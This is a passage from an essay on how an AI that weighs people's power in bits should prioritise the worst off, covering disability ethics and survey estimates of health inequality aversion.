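John and colleagues acknowledge a harsh consequence for people whose bad luck is recent. Someone who has just developed severe arthritis has less to gain from life-saving treatment, and gets no extra priority to compensate because their life so far has been good. An AI that combined each person's power across their lifetime would treat a newly disabled person the same way. An AI that looked only at the present would instead give no extra priority to someone who has just recovered from decades of illness.

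### Power as a limit on what the AI may do

The proposals so far divide a budget whose only purpose is to help people. Heitzig and Potham's constraint, under which an AI can serve a user as long as it keeps aggregate power from falling in the long run, allows an action only if

expected value of 2^(−L) ≤ 2^(−ηP) / (1 − γ)

where P is aggregate power now, L is long-term aggregate power after the action, and γ is the factor, slightly below 1, by which the AI discounts each further step into the future. When ξ, η and ρ are all 1, 2^(−P) is simply the sum of disempowerment, in which each person adds one divided by their number of options. The condition then means that the discounted total of future disempowerment may not exceed what it would be if today's sum never changed.

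This seems to avoid the bottomless pit, because the AI doesn't have to improve anybody's position. If a person has 0 bits and will stay there, the AI can ignore them and serve its user. The problem returns when someone's power would decline without the AI's help. Suppose the costly person has 1 bit, a thousand others have 20 bits each, and an illness will permanently take the costly person's bit unless the AI spends 10,000 units a day. The costly person adds 0.5 to the sum, and the others together add less than 0.001. If the costly person falls to 0 bits, the sum rises to about 1. Even unlimited gains for the others could reduce it by less than 0.001, so to keep the sum from rising, the AI has to keep the costly person at 0.997 bits or more.

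If the AI has 12,000 units a day, the constraint requires it to use about 10,000 on the treatment that preserves one person's last bit, which leaves about 2,000 for its user. If the treatment needs more units, the user gets less, and if it needs more than 12,000, the AI has no permissible action. Once the person loses the bit, the standard falls too, so the AI can serve its user again and doesn't have to restore the bit.

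A designer could instead compare each action with what would happen if the AI did nothing. Doing nothing would then always be permitted, so the AI would never be left without an option. But this would also allow the AI to let the illness progress, so a constraint meant to prevent disempowerment would only stop the AI from causing it.

### Are people pits?

Some philosophers reject the question of how to limit the claims of people who need the most resources. In 1999, Elizabeth Anderson objected to theories that compensate disabled people for supposedly inferior lives, which she said express pity. In her view, justice requires that everyone have what they need to take part in society as equals. An AI that followed this view would focus on what keeps a person from taking part rather than on what is wrong with them.

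That shift matters because the cost per bit depends only partly on the person. John and colleagues quote John Broome's remark that deafness is less bad for someone with access to the internet. Similarly, Dora, the wheelchair user, is expensive to help because the builders left a lift out of her building. An AI that capped its spending on her would make her bear the consequences of other people's decisions.

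The size of the costs is also in dispute. In *Disability and the Social Contract* (2007), Silvers and Michael Ashley Stein (not Mark Stein, the critic of Nussbaum) report that most of the costs of accommodating disabled people seem negligible. Many scholars also think that people without disabilities underestimate how well disabled people live. Elizabeth Barnes argues that a physical disability can be a mere difference, like a person's sex, that doesn't make life worse overall. A measure of power in bits would miss this if it counted the rooms Dora can't reach but not what she does instead. John and colleagues want people who live with a condition to play a large part in judging how much it lowers quality of life, and an AI's designers could likewise consult such people about which options matter.

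Nussbaum (2003), in *Beyond the Social Contract*, goes further by treating basic capabilities as non-negotiable entitlements, because a life worthy of human dignity requires them. If a person can't reach the threshold for all of them, society must still provide as many as possible, as fully as possible. On this view, an AI that stopped helping someone because the next bit of empowerment would take too many resources would be denying them something they were owed.

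Stein's bottomless-pit objection to this theory has less force if the thresholds are modest, and Nussbaum says they shouldn't be utopian. Alexander Kaufman has suggested that she may not give absolute priority to people below the threshold, which would also soften the problem, though Stein considers this a misreading. Stein also finds no principle in Nussbaum's theory for conflicts between two people below the threshold, and observes that in practice she settles them in a roughly utilitarian way.

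Many apparent pits probably disappear once the AI counts the lift as part of the building and asks Dora what she needs, but others remain. John and colleagues accept that a deaf person in an inclusive environment may do as well as anyone else. They doubt that people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which gradually destroys the ability to move and leads to an early death, do as well on average. When such a patient and another person who lacks basic power need the same resources, both can appeal to dignity, and the AI still has to decide whom to help.

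## How much priority people give to the worst off

Philosophical arguments allow a wide range of values for ε and ξ, the parameters that set how much priority a rule gives to people with less power. A designer could try to narrow that range by asking people what they would do. Economists have asked students and the general public such questions for more than forty years, mostly about health, education and money.

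Gaertner (2011), in *A Questionnaire-Experimental Study of Equity Evaluations Over Time*, recounts an early study in which Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel asked applicants to Hebrew University to divide goods justly between two people. The numbers describing how much each person would benefit were the same in every version of the question. Most applicants favoured the person who would otherwise be worse off when the goods met needs, but the most common choice was the division with the largest total when the goods satisfied tastes. This result is awkward for any rule based only on bits of power, because the number of bits doesn't show whether the power serves a need or a taste.

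### One disabled person or several children

Gaertner asked economics and business students at the University of Osnabrück in Germany how a small society should spend some money it had received. It could help a disabled person learn some very basic things, so that she would no longer depend on others for everything, or it could pay for an intelligent child's education. The child would be better off than the disabled person in either case. Gaertner then repeated the question, supposing that the money could educate two, three and then four children.

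| Year | Students | Always helped the disabled person | Switched to the children | Chose the child from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 65 | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| 1990 | 93 | 58% | 32% | 10% |
| 1993 | 81 | 49% | 38% | 12% |
| 2002 | 80 | 40% | 46% | 13% |
| 2003 | 99 | 32% | 52% | 14% |

In 2003, 24% of the students switched when there were two children, 23% when there were three and 4% when there were four. The decline in unconditional support remains significant after controlling for the students' age, sex and family background, but it wasn't steady. Gaertner and Jungeilges (1999), in *Evaluation via Extended Orderings*, report two groups from 1994 in which 61% always helped the disabled person. Gaertner suggests that students came to value education more because Germany's universities were short of money and its schools had done poorly in international tests.

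Answers varied even more between countries. Of 67 students in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1997–98, only 3% always helped the disabled person, and 34% switched as soon as there were two children. The questions were in English and about a fifth of these students answered in no clear pattern, so some may have misunderstood, but that can hardly explain the whole difference. *Equity, Responsibility and the Cultural Dimension* (Gaertner and Schwettmann 2007), which compares German, Austrian and Slovenian students, finds some convergence over time.

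The kind of benefit also mattered. In another of Gaertner and Jungeilges's questions, the better-off people would gain only good wine. At least 94% of every Osnabrück group kept favoring the worst off, however many wine lovers there were. Any rule with finite weights would favor the wine lovers once there were enough of them.

If all the gains in the first question are about equal in size, the students who switched at two children gave the disabled person's gain less than twice the weight of a child's. At ξ = 1, the exponential rule gives a weight that low only to someone less than one bit behind, and a person who depends on others for everything is probably much further behind. But Gaertner didn't specify how large the gains were, and the implied weights would be higher if each child gained much more than the disabled person did. The question also stops at four children, and a student who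 chose to help her every time might have switched at five or never, so these answers can't distinguish a weight of 512 from leximin.

### Trading years of health

Health economists can calculate ε from people's answers to numerical questions. In *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016) told people that the richest fifth of the population could expect 74 years in full health and the poorest fifth 62, then asked them to choose between two programmes. Programme A would add 7 years for the richest and 3 for the poorest. Programme B would add 3 years for the richest and 8 for the poorest, with the poorest group's gain falling by one year in each later question, down to 2. The two programmes add the same total when B gives the poorest 7 years, so anyone who still prefers B when it gives the poorest 6 is giving up some total health to narrow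 the gap.

| Smallest gain to the poorest at which a person still chooses B | ε | Weight on a small gain to the poorest, compared with the richest |
|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 6 years | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 5 years | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| 4 years | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 3 years or less | none fits | none fits |

Of the 244 people in England who gave usable answers, 82% were willing to sacrifice some total health. The median respondent chose B at 4 years but not at 3. *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands* (Robson, Harlass and Brück, 2026) used the same numbers, and the median Dutch respondent stopped at 5 years. This one-year difference in a single answer roughly doubles the estimate of ε, from 5.36 to 10.95.

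That difference can change a decision. The English study compares two ways to remind people about bowel cancer screening. Reminding everyone would add 4,000 QALYs per 100,000 people, while targeting the poorest would add 3,850 and reduce inequality. The targeted reminders are better if ε is above 8, which is true of the English median but not the Dutch one.

No concave rule fits people who choose B at 3 years. At that point B gives the poorest as much as A does and the richest 4 years less, so choosing it is levelling down. In England 27% of respondents did this, as did 14% in the Netherlands. They may value equality that highly, but the Dutch data suggest that some of them weren't thinking about the question. Among people who did badly on checks of attention and understanding, 20% of those whose answers could be classified chose B every time, even when it left the poorest worse off than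 A would. Among people who did well on the checks, only 5% did.

Excluding low-quality answers, however, can make a sample less representative. The Dutch estimate uses 472 of the 1,101 people who completed the survey, and older, poorer and less educated people were more likely to be excluded. Reweighting the sample by age, sex and education can only partly correct for this. Slejko, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Health Inequality Aversion in the United States*, could not classify 774 of 2,064 complete responses. The median ε among the rest was 12.12, and at least a quarter of them gave answers too extreme for any finite ε. *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, with 440 usable responses, reports a median of 9.1.

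According to the Dutch study, medians elsewhere range from 3.5 in Norway to 27 in Australia, but the surveys also differed in wording and in how strictly they screened answers. *How robust are value judgements of health inequality aversion?* (Ali, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2017) tested some of these effects on 135 people. Describing a specific programme of screening reminders instead of an abstract one cut the share of extremely inequality-averse answers by 19 percentage points. That share was also 11 to 21 points lower online than in discussion groups, perhaps because people want to look generous in front of others. Replacing gains of several years with gains of a few hours made little difference. The median respondent was averse to inequality in every version.

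The weight given to the worst off also depends on how health is measured. *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy* calculates that at ε = 10, gains to the most deprived group count 4.8 times as much as gains to the least deprived on one measure and 21.7 times as much on another. Experts at a workshop summarised in *Strengthening Methods and International Evidence on Health Inequality Aversion* (2026) concluded that people often have incomplete or inconsistent preferences, and that broad categories are more reliable than exact values of ε. That seems right, so a designer shouldn't put 10.95 into an AI's objective as if it were a measured constant.

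Other methods give lower values. In Hurley, Mentzakis and Walli-Attaei's *Inequality aversion in income, health, and income-related health*, nearly half of the participants showed very little aversion to inequality in health, and average aversion was greater for income. But *How does exposure to COVID-19 influence health and income inequality aversion?* reports almost no aversion to income inequality when researchers ask how much money may be lost in a transfer from rich to poor, and much more when people choose between whole income distributions.

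### Dividing a budget

The study closest to the budget example is Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti's *Aversion to Health Inequality* (2023). They asked 337 adults in the UK to divide a budget among three imaginary people. Each person's years of health equalled the resources they received times a multiplier that differed from person to person. As in the budget example, everyone started at zero and needed a constant amount of resources for each additional unit. Giving everything to the person with the highest multiplier produced the largest total, but no participant consistently did that.

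More than three quarters of participants gave more resources to the people who benefited less from them. In the power family, this requires an ε above 1, so most participants wanted more help for these people than the product of bits would give. The median participant's ε was 3.2, but a single value fitted to everyone's choices together was 1.4. Even within one experiment, the answer depends on how researchers combine people's views.

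Robson and colleagues also found that a power rule fitted the choices slightly better than an exponential one. This is weak evidence against using Heitzig and Potham's form for people's power, because the difference was small and the choices were about years of health.

### From years of health to bits

If a designer applied these values of ε directly to bits, the exchange and budget examples would have the following results.

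| Source of ε | ε | Eleventh bits that equal Ana's second bit | Costly person's share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK sliders, all choices together | 1.4 | 16 | 1.4% |
| UK sliders, median participant | 3.2 | 660 | 36% |
| Dutch survey, median | 5.36 | 64,000 | 64% |
| English survey, median | 10.95 | 15 billion | 81% |

The exponential rule at ξ = 1 values Ana's second bit as much as 512 eleventh bits, equivalent to an ε of about 3.1. On this reading, the rule gives the worst off about as much priority as the median slider participant did and far less than respondents in the two surveys did, so someone who thinks 512 to 1 is absurdly high can't simply appeal to public opinion.

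But the surveys didn't cover anyone as far behind as Ana. The poorest fifth had 84% as many healthy years as the richest, while Ana has a tenth as many bits as the others. Respondents' answers implied a weight of about 2.6 or 7 across a modest gap, and the formula extrapolates this to thousands or billions across Ana's much larger one. Nebel and Stefánsson's calibration dilemmas give us reason to be wary of such extrapolation.

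The result also depends on where zero is set. Counting only healthy years after the fiftieth would give the two groups 12 and 24 years instead of 62 and 74. The Dutch weight of 2.6 would then correspond to an ε of 1.4, and the English weight of 7 to an ε of 2.8. A health survey can't determine which zero corresponds to having no choice.

For the exponential rule, a designer would instead need to know how many bits the gap of 12 healthy years equals. If it equals one bit, the Dutch answers imply a ξ of 1.4 and the English answers 2.8. If it equals nine bits, like the gap between Ana and the others, ξ is only 0.15 or 0.31, and Ana's second bit counts 2.6 or 7 times as much as another person's eleventh, compared with 512 times at ξ = 1. Nobody has a good reason to choose either conversion, so health surveys can't settle whether ξ = 1 is too high.

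The shares in the last column would probably surprise the respondents. Few people who chose programme B were imagining one person taking 81% of a budget shared by 1,001 people. In Daniels's informal polls, most people stopped favouring the worst-off patients once those patients would benefit very little, which suggests that many respondents would object to such a split.

### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

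In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) asked participants in a harvesting game to choose a principle for an AI assistant. Some players had better positions than others, and the assistant could either give priority to the worst-off player or try to maximize the group's total harvest. Some participants knew their own position when they chose, while others chose without knowing it, behind a version of Rawls's veil of ignorance. Google DeepMind (2023), where the researchers worked, presents the veil as a way to select principles for AI when people disagree about values.

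Across five studies with 2,508 participants, people behind a veil of ignorance chose priority for the worst off more often than people who knew their position. They were also more likely to stand by their choice after learning their position, even if another principle would have served them better. Attitudes to risk did not adequately explain the difference, and people behind the veil more often gave fairness as their reason. This counts against the suspicion, dating back to Harsanyi, that choices behind the veil merely reflect risk aversion.

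The experiment offered only two principles, though, so it can't help much to estimate ε. A participant with an ε of 2 and one who believes in leximin may both choose to help the worst-off player. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, the researchers note that they tested the AI only as an assistant in a harvesting scenario and would like to see whether the results hold for other uses of AI and in other regions.

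### How much authority these answers have

The surveys show little support for either extreme, the plain sum or leximin, as a rule for health. Large majorities in England, the Netherlands and the United States would sacrifice some total health for a more equal distribution. In the Netherlands, 73% of respondents gave answers that fit a finite positive ε, and only 1% gave answers that fit maximin.

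A majority can still be wrong about what is fair. The Osnabrück students of 2003 gave a disabled person much less priority than those of 1989 had, and nothing suggests that they knew something about disability that the earlier students didn't. An AI designed around the 2003 answers would have treated that person very differently from one designed around the 1989 answers. People who take a lot of resources to help are also a small minority, so the median respondent will rarely be one of them. In the American survey, Black respondents and those with lower incomes gave somewhat more priority to the worse off than others did.

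The worst off may also warrant a different degree of priority when the good is power rather than health. Others have reason to fear a large gain in one person's power, but not a rich person's extra year of health. If someone already has a thousand options, respondents might treat further options like the wine in Gaertner and Jungeilges's question.

Researchers could ask about power directly by describing what people would be able to do. They could ask respondents to choose between giving a second option to someone who has only one and doubling the options of a growing number of people who already have a thousand. They could then repeat the question with every number of options multiplied by a thousand. Under the exponential rule, the number of people needed to outweigh the worst-off person would be the same in both questions, but under a power rule for bits it would be much lower in the second.
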